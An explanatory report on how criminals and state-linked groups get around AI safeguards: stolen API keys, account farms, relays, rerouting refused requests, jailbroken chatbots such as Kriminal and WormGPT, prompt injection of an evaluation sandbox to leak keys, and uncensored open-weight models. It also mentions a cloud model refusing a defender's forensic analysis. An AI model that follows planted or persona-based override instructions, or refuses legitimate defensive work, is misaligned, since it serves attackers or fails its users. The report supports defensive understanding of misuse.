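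The attribution to China also rests largely on evidence Anthropic has not published. Klein said the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese groups, and that their targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop work for a Chinese holiday, which is suggestive but easy to fake. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. MITRE ATT&CK calls the group's connection to China "likely", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence".

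Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic did not propose any rules for such models in its report, but Graham cited the campaign before Congress while calling for government testing of AI models and warning against letting advanced chips reach China. The case was therefore politically useful to Anthropic, though this has no bearing on whether the break-ins happened.

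### Sub-agents and stored instructions spread

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the method it had described in the GTG-1002 case had spread to every type of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Several groups behind later agent-run intrusions used attack frameworks that anyone can download, or adapted versions of them. These frameworks supply much of the engineering that Klein had called the hardest part. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar shift from basic prompting to autonomous frameworks with several agents.

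One of the groups in Anthropic's report, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese speakers who probably lived in the city of Changsha. Two were undergraduates. The group had a lead agent split the work of scouting targets and exploring hacked networks among many sub-agents running in parallel. The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so it could resume a campaign without describing it again.

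Stored files saved the operators time, but they were a poor way to hide intent from the model. A session that begins with a list of targets and stolen passwords contains more evidence of wrongdoing than most single requests. Anthropic does not explain why its safeguards allowed such sessions to continue. It presents stored files mainly as a way to sustain and expand operations, so any concealment may often be a side effect.

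Propagandists used stored files too. One operator, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, gave Claude the same master file in hundreds of sessions. The file openly stated the aim of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide and named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

A network aligned with the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK stored rules in its shared agents' memory, including banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The agents could then produce material without a person directing each session. Anthropic found that central files like these also divided the work among people who did not need to coordinate or even know who the others were.

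Operators can hide more by never showing the model the plan. In the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, reused templates and standing instructions showed that the operators had done most of their planning offline. They gave Claude topics and talking points and had it write the scripts, posts and staff contracts.

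## Stolen keys, disposable accounts and unauthorised resellers

Besides using cover stories and split tasks on the model itself, people evade regional blocks, identity checks and account bans, which depend on knowing who the customer is. They use someone else's account, run so many accounts that losing one hardly matters, or buy access from a reseller. A reseller is an unauthorised intermediary that sells the use of a developer's model and hides who is using it.

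### How a key reaches a criminal

An API key works for anyone who copies it unless the owner has restricted it, for example to certain network addresses. According to Anthropic, resellers' compromised access comes most often from keys that customers accidentally left in public code, phone apps, websites or chatbots. Thieves search these places constantly. The security company GitGuardian counted almost 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25 percent more than the year before. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), which cites the count, cautions that finding a secret doesn't establish that it still worked or that anyone abused it. The count also covers secrets of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often AI keys leak.

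Other keys come from computers infected with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, keys and session tokens. A session token is data that a website stores in the browser to keep the user logged in. The site issues the token after checking the password and any second factor, so a thief who loads it into another browser can skip both checks.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examines data stolen from 5,871 infected machines, which criminals gave away on Telegram in August 2026 to advertise their paid subscriptions. Okta, which sells login software, found 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for four AI services. Google tokens were far more common, but they give access to Google accounts in general, so they are weaker evidence of interest in AI.

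Some thieves collect keys on a larger scale. An operation that the security company Check Point tracks as Zerofot took almost 3,000 working API keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks, according to ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish news report. In March 2026 the criminal group TeamPCP reached many companies by planting a credential stealer in popular software projects. One of the projects was a gateway that businesses use to connect to several AI developers, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the theft could expose many AI keys.

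Thieves usually test stolen access before using or selling it. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes criminals who scan the internet for unprotected AI services, check what each one can do and sell access through Telegram and Discord. Brokers pass stolen keys and session tokens to resellers, who use each one until its allowance runs out, then switch to the next. Some sellers add a jailbreak to the stolen access, as the network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 did.

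### Loot, computing power and cover

According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a criminal compute, cover and something to sell, since there are established markets for AI access.

An attacker with a stolen key uses compute that is billed to the key's owner. An AI agent carrying out a break-in sends many requests, so the bills can be large. Okta cites one organisation that lost nearly $1 million, an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits and a software architect who got a bill for $25,000. Owners can limit the damage by capping spending on each key.

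A stolen key hides the thief because the developer's records name the key's owner. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist who attacked European political parties both used stolen keys in their attacks. If a developer discovers such an attack and closes the account, it cuts off a paying customer who has done nothing wrong. It can revoke the key instead, but a thief with a stock of keys will switch to another. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) lists this resilience as one attraction of stolen keys, along with not having to register.

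Some attackers don't need a key, because companies that run their own AI servers or gateways sometimes leave them open to requests from anyone on the internet. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoy servers the security firm set up to attract such people. Between March and May 2026, three operators used the decoys to power their own tools. Two were running automated frameworks for breaking into systems. The third had a coding agent with a persona written to suppress refusals, so this operator evidently expected to need a jailbreak as well as free, anonymous access.

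### GTG-50020 and the search for an unreleased model

A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted AI companies. It had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

The group then attacked a vendor that ran an automated sandbox, an isolated environment for evaluating AI. It planted malicious instructions in the sandbox, which caused the system to expose its credentials, including the vendor's working API keys for several AI developers. The group's tools automatically switched to the stolen keys, and the group kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the vendor's expense.

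After finding a method that worked, the group repeated it with small changes against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic did not report how many of these companies lost keys. The group's stated goal was to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed.

Anthropic stresses that the stolen keys belonged to customers and that the group never got into Anthropic's own systems. That is reassuring about Anthropic's security, but stolen customer keys can still put other developers at risk, because AI vendors and outside evaluators may hold keys to several developers' models. Some also have access to models that ordinary customers can't use, and Anthropic says other criminals have tried to reach restricted models through such companies.

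### Account farms and relays

Account farms create accounts in bulk. Their operators automate the sign-up forms and use disposable email addresses, virtual or stolen payment cards, and household internet connections to make each account look like it belongs to a different person. Free trials and introductory credits make this profitable.

Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service with 881 users that sold access to Claude for 5 to 15 percent of the official price. The service openly explained that it gathered cloud accounts with free credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gave new customers, and sent each request through one of them. Another seller offered accounts with an AI video company for $40. This seller had a history of cheating customers, but gave Okta a sound reason for choosing a newly created account over a hacked one, which was that the company was less likely to shut it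 down.

The service that sold Claude was a relay, which forwards a customer's request through one of its own accounts and returns the answer. The software is easy to find. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a service that other programs can use. Of these projects, 93 percent were created in 2026. The paper traced 1,588 routes from the projects to AI services. On 19.1 percent of those routes, the software could choose or rotate between accounts, so a user with several accounts could use each one's free allowance. The paper also cites a project that used the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle to write code.

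Most people who use relays are probably not criminals. Many want a lower price or live where the AI company doesn't sell access. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises an investigation by the think tank ChinaTalk, reports that developers in China can buy access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in the code of 187 academic papers.

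State-linked hackers have tried the same tools. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC6201, a group it links to China, had tried to use a publicly available script to register premium AI accounts and immediately cancel them. The script supposedly handled the whole process, including CAPTCHAs and text-message verification codes. Cancelling immediately would presumably let the group use a trial without paying for the subscription. Google did not say whether the group obtained any accounts.

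The evidence is stronger for UNC5673, another group linked to China, which targets governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia. Google found that the group used relay software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which also lets users share the cost. Google did not report what the group asked the models to do through the pool.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that attackers were combining automated frameworks with either cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*.

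### Why pooled traffic is hard to police

Suppose a relay has 200 accounts and 50 customers, one of whom is scouting a company's network for weaknesses. The relay spreads his requests across its accounts, where they are mixed with other customers' requests for things like essays and website code. An investigator who opens one account sees a few of his questions and no consistent purpose. The payment details and network addresses belong to the relay. If the developer bans an account, the relay sends his next request through another, and he may not notice.

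Pooling therefore scatters one person's requests much as task splitting does, but the software does it automatically. The developer also can no longer exclude that person, though the model can still refuse each request.

Relays leave traces, and Google recommends that developers look for network data associated with relay software. Anthropic identified one relay partly because its operators logged in through the same proxies as an account farm the company had already banned. The relay had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it to draft an entire research grant application in about an hour.

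Identity checks make account farming more expensive because a farm needs a convincing person for each account. GTG-50020 got round such checks on other kinds of service by sending victims to lookalike verification pages that passed their details to the real ones. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group captured the verified session. Anthropic did not report that the group used this method to open AI accounts, but a check that relies on a document and a live face could be vulnerable to it.

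### What resellers do to their customers

People who buy from a reseller lose the developer's protections. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but gave customers answers from a different AI model. The group's software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

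Other criminals ran similar shops with fake versions of popular AI software, including Claude Code. If a victim noticed the theft and reset an account, the malware on the machine stole the next login too.

Resellers that don't steal passwords may still supply the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three resellers by comparing their answers with those characteristic of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent when the researchers used it directly and about 37 percent through the resellers. Such tests can't prove which model produced an answer or that a reseller meant to deceive, but they give buyers good reason for doubt. They also complicate the evidence on misuse, because a criminal who boasts of jailbreaking Claude through a cheap reseller may never have used Claude.

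Customers who connect an agent to a relay take a further risk, because the agent may carry out any commands the relay sends back. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites earlier research that found malicious relays capable of altering these commands or stealing customers' secrets.

A relay can also save its customers' conversations and sell them for illicit distillation, in which a company trains a copy on another model's answers without permission. Since February 2026, Anthropic has detected campaigns by seven Chinese labs, some of which used relays and fake accounts to question Claude directly. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. It also attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days and 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days. Alibaba's campaign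 peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic competes with these labs, and outsiders can't check its figures. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week. The main misuse concern is that the copy can acquire some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

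### Sending refused requests to another model

The virologists' platform that Anthropic uncovered in May 2026 used hidden access to get round both refusals and account checks. It sent its users' traffic through American infrastructure, so their requests seemed to come from a country where Anthropic sells Claude. That traffic left no stored conversations to review. However, the developers did their own programming with Claude through resellers and fake accounts where conversations were stored, which probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about their plans.

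The developers saw the researchers as customers who disliked being blocked. At first the platform switched models only for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days, and the developers changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models from the start. Before releasing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude.

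This change also removed a source of warning. Under the new design, the blocked request that first led Anthropic to the platform would have gone straight to another company, bypassing Anthropic's classifier. Detection would then have depended on that company, which the developers had chosen for its weaker safeguards. Anthropic shared its findings with the other affected AI labs but did not name them publicly or say how many of the rerouted requests their models answered. It also did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

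A single developer can do little about this kind of rerouting, because stricter refusals give users more reason to switch to another model. Zhipu's researchers switched manually when they wanted to copy the hacking abilities of American models. According to Anthropic, they gave up on Claude Fable after its safeguards interfered, then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged both to have weaker safeguards.

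## The market for jailbreaks and criminal chatbots

Models can still refuse requests from customers with stolen or pooled access, so some sellers also promise a way around refusals. A jailbreak service sells bypass prompts or access to an already jailbroken model. Researchers who have examined these products have mostly found a commercial model or a free download behind them, although sellers often present them as their own AI with no rules.

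### Prompts, subscriptions and unlocked access

The simplest product is a prompt that the buyer pastes into an ordinary chatbot. Widely known prompts tend to fail, so each new model creates demand for new ones. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* from June 2026 describes criminal forum users discussing alleged jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of the models' release. A Telegram channel also offered jailbreaks for older Claude models.

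People who subscribe to a criminal chatbot don't have to use jailbreak prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in November 2025 that sellers priced these tools much like conventional ones. Free versions carried advertisements, and subscribers paid more for extras such as image generation. Sellers of almost every notable tool promised that it would help with phishing.

Other sellers provide a commercial model with its filters bypassed. Storm-2139's customers, for example, used Microsoft's service to make images it was supposed to block.

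The security company ReliaQuest also found people selling discounted premium accounts and custom work, such as building AI call centres. Since January 2026, Sophos researchers have seen more criminals trying to hire AI specialists or partner with them. Several known recruiters advertised for prompt engineers, presumably because the standard products didn't do what they wanted.

### Inside a typical service

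When a customer types a question, the seller's software forwards it to someone else's model, along with hidden instructions to play an unscrupulous character and ignore the model's rules. The software returns the answer under the seller's brand. As with other resellers, the model's developer doesn't see who the customer is.

SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) reports that anyone can find Kriminal, a chatbot for cybercriminals, through Google. The chatbot has a free version and four paid plans, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Customers can also buy a dossier on a person for 55 to 90 cents or have a cryptocurrency payment traced for 12 cents.

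Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal was a jailbroken version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Kriminal's operators advertise it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but the site's code listed Grok as the main engine. When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it replied that it was Grok 4 and output its hidden instructions, which told the model to answer requests whether or not they were legal.

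Neither clue would be conclusive alone, because models can misidentify themselves and code can contain leftovers, but together they make a good case. The evidence that Kriminal also used Claude is weaker, because Claude appeared only in the code, which didn't show how the operators got access.

SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) says that Kriminal "owns almost nothing it sells". That makes the service cheap to set up but fragile. ThreatDown points out that every part comes from a legitimate company with staff who handle abuse complaints, and any of those companies could cut it off.

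### WormGPT and FraudGPT

WormGPT, the first famous criminal chatbot, used GPT-J instead of a commercial model. GPT-J was a small model that the research group EleutherAI had published for anyone to download. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, WormGPT's creator announced it on Hack Forums in March 2023 and released it in June. Subscriptions cost €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

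WormGPT's creators blamed media attention when they announced its closure on 8 August 2023, the day the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the person behind it. By then it had competitors. FraudGPT had appeared in July at about €90 a month, and its sellers promised phishing emails, malicious code and hacking tutorials. Others followed within weeks, including DarkBERT, DarkBARD and Evil-GPT.

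WormGPT is one of the few services whose income outsiders have been able to estimate. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced $28,325 in payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The last payments arrived about five weeks after the announced closure. The researchers say the amounts fitted the advertised prices, but the 57 Ethereum payments averaged only about $27, less than a month's subscription. Nearly all the money came from 27 Bitcoin payments averaging almost $1,000, so some customers must have bought more than a month's access.

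That is decent money for one person, but small for organised crime.

### What the researchers' purchases could do

Lin and colleagues also tried to obtain the 14 paid services they identified in 2023, and got working samples of nine, two of them free. They worked out which models were behind these services by reading source code and monitoring network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier to recognise the style of different models' answers. In tests, about 87 percent of its identifications were correct.

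The researchers gave each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. The table shows how often seven of the services answered a request for malicious code with code that at least compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a runnable program.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model behind it | Answers with code that compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 67% |
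| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | A version of Meta's Llama 2 without refusals | 21% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI GPT-3.5 | 5% |

Price was a poor indicator of quality. EscapeGPT and XXXGPT apparently used the same model, yet one produced usable code far more often, so the quality of the seller's jailbreak probably matters a great deal. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT ran without a jailbreak prompt on older OpenAI models that the researchers classed as uncensored. When OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

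Most of the attack programs the services wrote did not work. The researchers asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software, and got 50. Of these, 22 compiled but none worked. Eight only printed a description of the flaw. On a training system built to be easy to attack, seven of 39 programs succeeded.

The services wrote readable phishing emails, but these weren't especially convincing. In a survey of 83 adults in the United States, participants recognised 78 percent of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The gap was wider for fake websites, at 73 percent compared with 58 percent. The survey left out sender and web addresses, which often help people recognise real phishing.

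These results probably overstate how well the services of 2023 worked, since the researchers took their requests from the sellers' own advertisements. They are also a poor guide to what a buyer gets today, because a seller who replaces GPT-3.5 with a 2026 model has a far better product without improving anything else.

The researchers found another 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where people publish chatbots based on existing models. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of them. Their jailbreaks were unreliable. When the researchers asked for a phishing website, the chatbots refused on ethical grounds about half the time.

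### New services under the WormGPT name

After WormGPT closed, other sellers took over the name. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, bought access to two later versions advertised on BreachForums, another criminal forum. One had appeared in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both were Telegram chatbots, and each wrote a phishing email and a script to collect Windows passwords when he asked.

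Simonovich then used jailbreak techniques on the chatbots. The newer one responded that it was powered by Grok and revealed hidden instructions for getting past Grok's safeguards. The older one's instructions were not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". It also gave technical details that matched Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, and Simonovich had high confidence in the match. Since anyone can download Mixtral, the older chatbot's seller may not have needed a commercial developer's service.

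Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found many more Telegram channels and chatbots using the WormGPT name, and thought it very unlikely that any had a real connection to the original. They also examined KawaiiGPT, a free program that offered similar functions by passing requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2.

### Xanthorox's claim to independence

Xanthorox's seller claimed not to depend on other companies in this way. According to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, the creator announced the chatbot on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025. A subscription cost $300 a month. The advertisements described a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and phishing material.

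Xanthorox's creator publicly said it was for ethical hacking and research, and warned that criminal use could lead to a ban. Such claims are common in this market. Digital Watch's *Underground AI tools marketed for hacking raise alarms among cybersecurity experts* notes that forums promote some of these models as tools for penetration testing.

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a custom model. Its operators had connected these products with open-source software. Ciancaglini and Sancho had also concluded that Xanthorox sent requests to mainstream models through concealed channels. Google has stronger evidence than researchers can get by questioning a chatbot, because it can examine the accounts that were using Gemini.

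Publicity made Xanthorox look more advanced than anyone had shown it to be. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* called a screen recording of Xanthorox an advertising stunt and said alarmed posts on security blogs had added to the product's mystique.

Some sellers still claim to have built their own models. The operator of MessiahGPT, which costs from $8 a month, says it was trained from scratch on material such as dark web archives and leaked documents. Paubox reports that no independent test supports the operator's comparison of it with leading models. Training a model from scratch isn't impossible for a seller, but a competitive one takes a great deal of money, data and expertise, and jailbreaking an existing model provides most of the benefit. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models on criminals' own infrastructure in their review of 2025.

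### Storm-2139 and the sale of Microsoft's image generator

Storm-2139 was an international network that used stolen keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against members of the network, gives the fullest account. The complaint contains one side's allegations, though Microsoft could examine its own systems.

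In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was making prohibited content with keys belonging to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft says members of the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources, but it doesn't know exactly how they got every key.

The network's software had two main parts. One was a simple page where users could describe the image they wanted without writing code. The other was a relay that used the stolen keys to reach DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator.

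The image filters still applied to people using stolen keys. Microsoft's service checks both the user's description and the output for harmful content, and it rewrites descriptions to make them safer. The network's software tried to prevent the rewriting and reported when a filter had rejected a description. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, this feedback let users identify the phrases that triggered the filter and avoid them. The software could also remove the hidden data that marks an image as AI-made.

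Microsoft says that members made thousands of harmful images, including misogynistic content and sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. It kept the images and the celebrities' names out of its filings to avoid spreading the material, so outsiders can't tell how many of the images showed real people. Of the seven users listed in the complaint, three had used the stolen access but did not appear to have broken Microsoft's content rules.

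Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people as the main developers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

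According to the complaint, Krysiak and Tấn had relays for several companies' AI services besides Microsoft's, and Yuen had one for Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

The network's earnings are harder to establish. After the lawsuit became public, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and they had reason to exaggerate other people's sales. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message about a chat server, allegedly run by Krysiak, that offered Azure access for more than $100. The sender insisted that the people Microsoft was originally suing "don't even sell anything". An email to the lawyers also mentioned a relay with more than 3,500 users.

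The page for making images was free to anyone who found it. What customers paid for was probably the stolen access.

### Mentions, sales and use

Counting forum posts about language models greatly overstates the number of malicious AI services for sale. Lin and colleagues searched nine criminal marketplaces and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. Only 25 of these, fewer than one in 500, advertised a malicious AI service, and a single seller had posted 11 of them.

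Audience figures are also weak evidence of use. The Telegram channel for the Mixtral-based WormGPT had about 7,500 members, but they were not necessarily paying subscribers. Kriminal's own dashboard listed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if those unverified numbers are right, they come to about eight messages per user, which suggests that most people were just trying it out.

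Free chatbots seem to attract more activity. On FlowGPT, the malicious chatbots in the Malla study averaged a usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Many users of the malicious chatbots may have been curious rather than criminal.

There is even less evidence that the products contributed to actual crimes. Lin and colleagues compared the services' output with 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing pages and found no close match. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, had no earlier record of the code the services generated. These checks could easily miss real use, since a chatbot seldom writes the same thing twice and the email collection was small.

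The prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered are better evidence of use, but they come from mainstream applications such as Claude Code and Cursor, so they would not normally include what someone typed into a Telegram chatbot. They do show that specialist sellers face strong competition, because people who can get help from a mainstream application by giving a simple cover story don't need to buy a jailbreak.

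Researchers disagree about how settled the market is. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that it had matured in 2025, and Ciancaglini and Sancho saw it consolidating around a few durable sellers. In June 2026 the security company Rapid7 called it volatile, uneven and strongly affected by hype, with real demand but many short-lived services. Both descriptions would fit a market with a few lasting brands and a changing set of imitators. Kriminal's rise suggests that newcomers can still find an audience.

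### How sellers cheat their customers

Some buyers get nothing for their money. Lin and colleagues paid for ten services, and three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, never provided access. Other buyers also said they paid for WormGPT and never received access. Their complaints appeared in separate forum discussions, so a buyer who read only the advertisement would have missed them. Ten purchases made in 2023 are too few and too old to estimate the rate of fraud today.

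Buyers who do get access may be paying for something they could get for free. Lin and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts already published online could produce material very similar to the paid services' output. EscapeGPT's hidden instructions closely resembled one of these public prompts. Rapid7 also found sellers offering repackaged public models at inflated prices. Convenience may justify some of the cost, especially for a buyer who can't write a working prompt.

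Imitators profit from the famous names, and some may be seeking larger sums. One website using the WormGPT brand invited people to invest in a new model and claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors. Ciancaglini and Sancho doubted the figure and were still investigating it. Other sellers steal from their customers, as the fake Claude shops did by taking login details.

Criminals who believe a service's false privacy claims may lose more than the subscription fee. Xanthorox's customers paid for a private, self-hosted system, but their requests went to outside companies, including Google. Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

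## Open models with their refusals removed

People who want the privacy that Xanthorox's seller falsely promised can run an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer of such a model has published its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for others to download. If the model refuses a request, the user can look for an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses.

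### What the developer can no longer do

A person can run a downloaded model without an account, so the developer has no customer to identify or ban. The requests stay on the user's machine, where the developer's classifiers and investigators can't examine them. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but people with the right skills can remove them by editing the model or training it further. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a large model in 2024 for less than $200. The change is permanent because the developer can't recall a file that people have already copied, even if it trains its next model to resist the jailbreaks it discovers.

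10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes an account that had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. The account and its models later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs says other copies are still circulating.

Some oversight is still possible when someone without a powerful enough computer pays a company to run the model, because the company has their payment details and could inspect their requests. Few companies seem to offer uncensored models this way. When Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for hosted models in October 2025, only one of the 529 on offer was uncensored. 10a Labs found one commercial service that had commissioned its own uncensored model and charged customers by the amount of text they sent. Volunteers repackaged that model in 73 versions that anyone could run without the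 service.

People also have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a "safety penalty" for security teams, whose defensive work can look like an attack. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was dealing with a breach, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data.

### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. His search terms also included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that people intended only for interactive fiction.

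He then gave 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instructions, to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test did not establish whether any of the advice would have worked.

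The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, but this total doesn't measure how many people downloaded the models or what they did with them. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and someone may download the same model again each time they start a new rented server. Download figures were also missing for about a tenth of the repositories. For comparison, one ordinary Qwen model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads.

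Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on home computers. Three accounts produced 52 percent of the compressed copies. The company used GPT-5 to sort its search results and did not check the sorting by hand, so its totals are approximate. It found that output rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after the November 2025 release of software that automated the removal of refusals.

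Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a broader definition of "uncensored" and reached a larger number, 11,598 models on Hugging Face. They counted any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. They mapped which models derived from which others and inferred from the map which ones lacked safeguards. They then tested a random sample of 84 and confirmed that all of them met the definition. The most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B, an ordinary model that its French developer had released without moderation.

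ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) gives the most recent count. In July 2026, ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models whose labels advertised their lack of refusals, with over 22 million downloads in 30 days. That is about half the all-time download total that Sokhansanj had recorded ten months earlier. Demand has probably grown a great deal, although the two searches used different terms and automated systems may account for many of the downloads.

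### Models left open to strangers

Some people who run their own models also let anyone on the internet use them, perhaps often by accident. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find computers that ran a popular program for local models and accepted requests from the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 in 130 countries. A little over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

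The total is higher than the number of computers available at any one time. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The result also depends heavily on the method. According to TechInformed, a Cisco study in 2025 found only about 1,100 exposed servers of the same kind.

Most of these computers ran ordinary models. SentinelLABS found at least 201, or roughly one in 870, where the model had standard written instructions to ignore safety rules. The true number set up to ignore those rules is higher, because the researchers could read the instructions on only some of the machines, and a model altered to remove its refusals wouldn't need such instructions.

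Nearly half of the exposed computers ran models that could use tools, for example to execute code. A stranger could use one of these computers to write spam or run an attack at the owner's expense, and the victim's records would show the owner's address. Three operators used Zenity Labs' decoy servers in this way. SentinelLABS counted the exposed computers but did not report what strangers had asked them to do.

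### Who uses uncensored models

Most published cases of AI misuse began with a developer reading its own usage records, but a model run on a private computer leaves the developer no such records. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, points out that this makes it hard to know fully how people use open-weight models. Investigators have to rely on forum posts, published software and files that criminals leave exposed.

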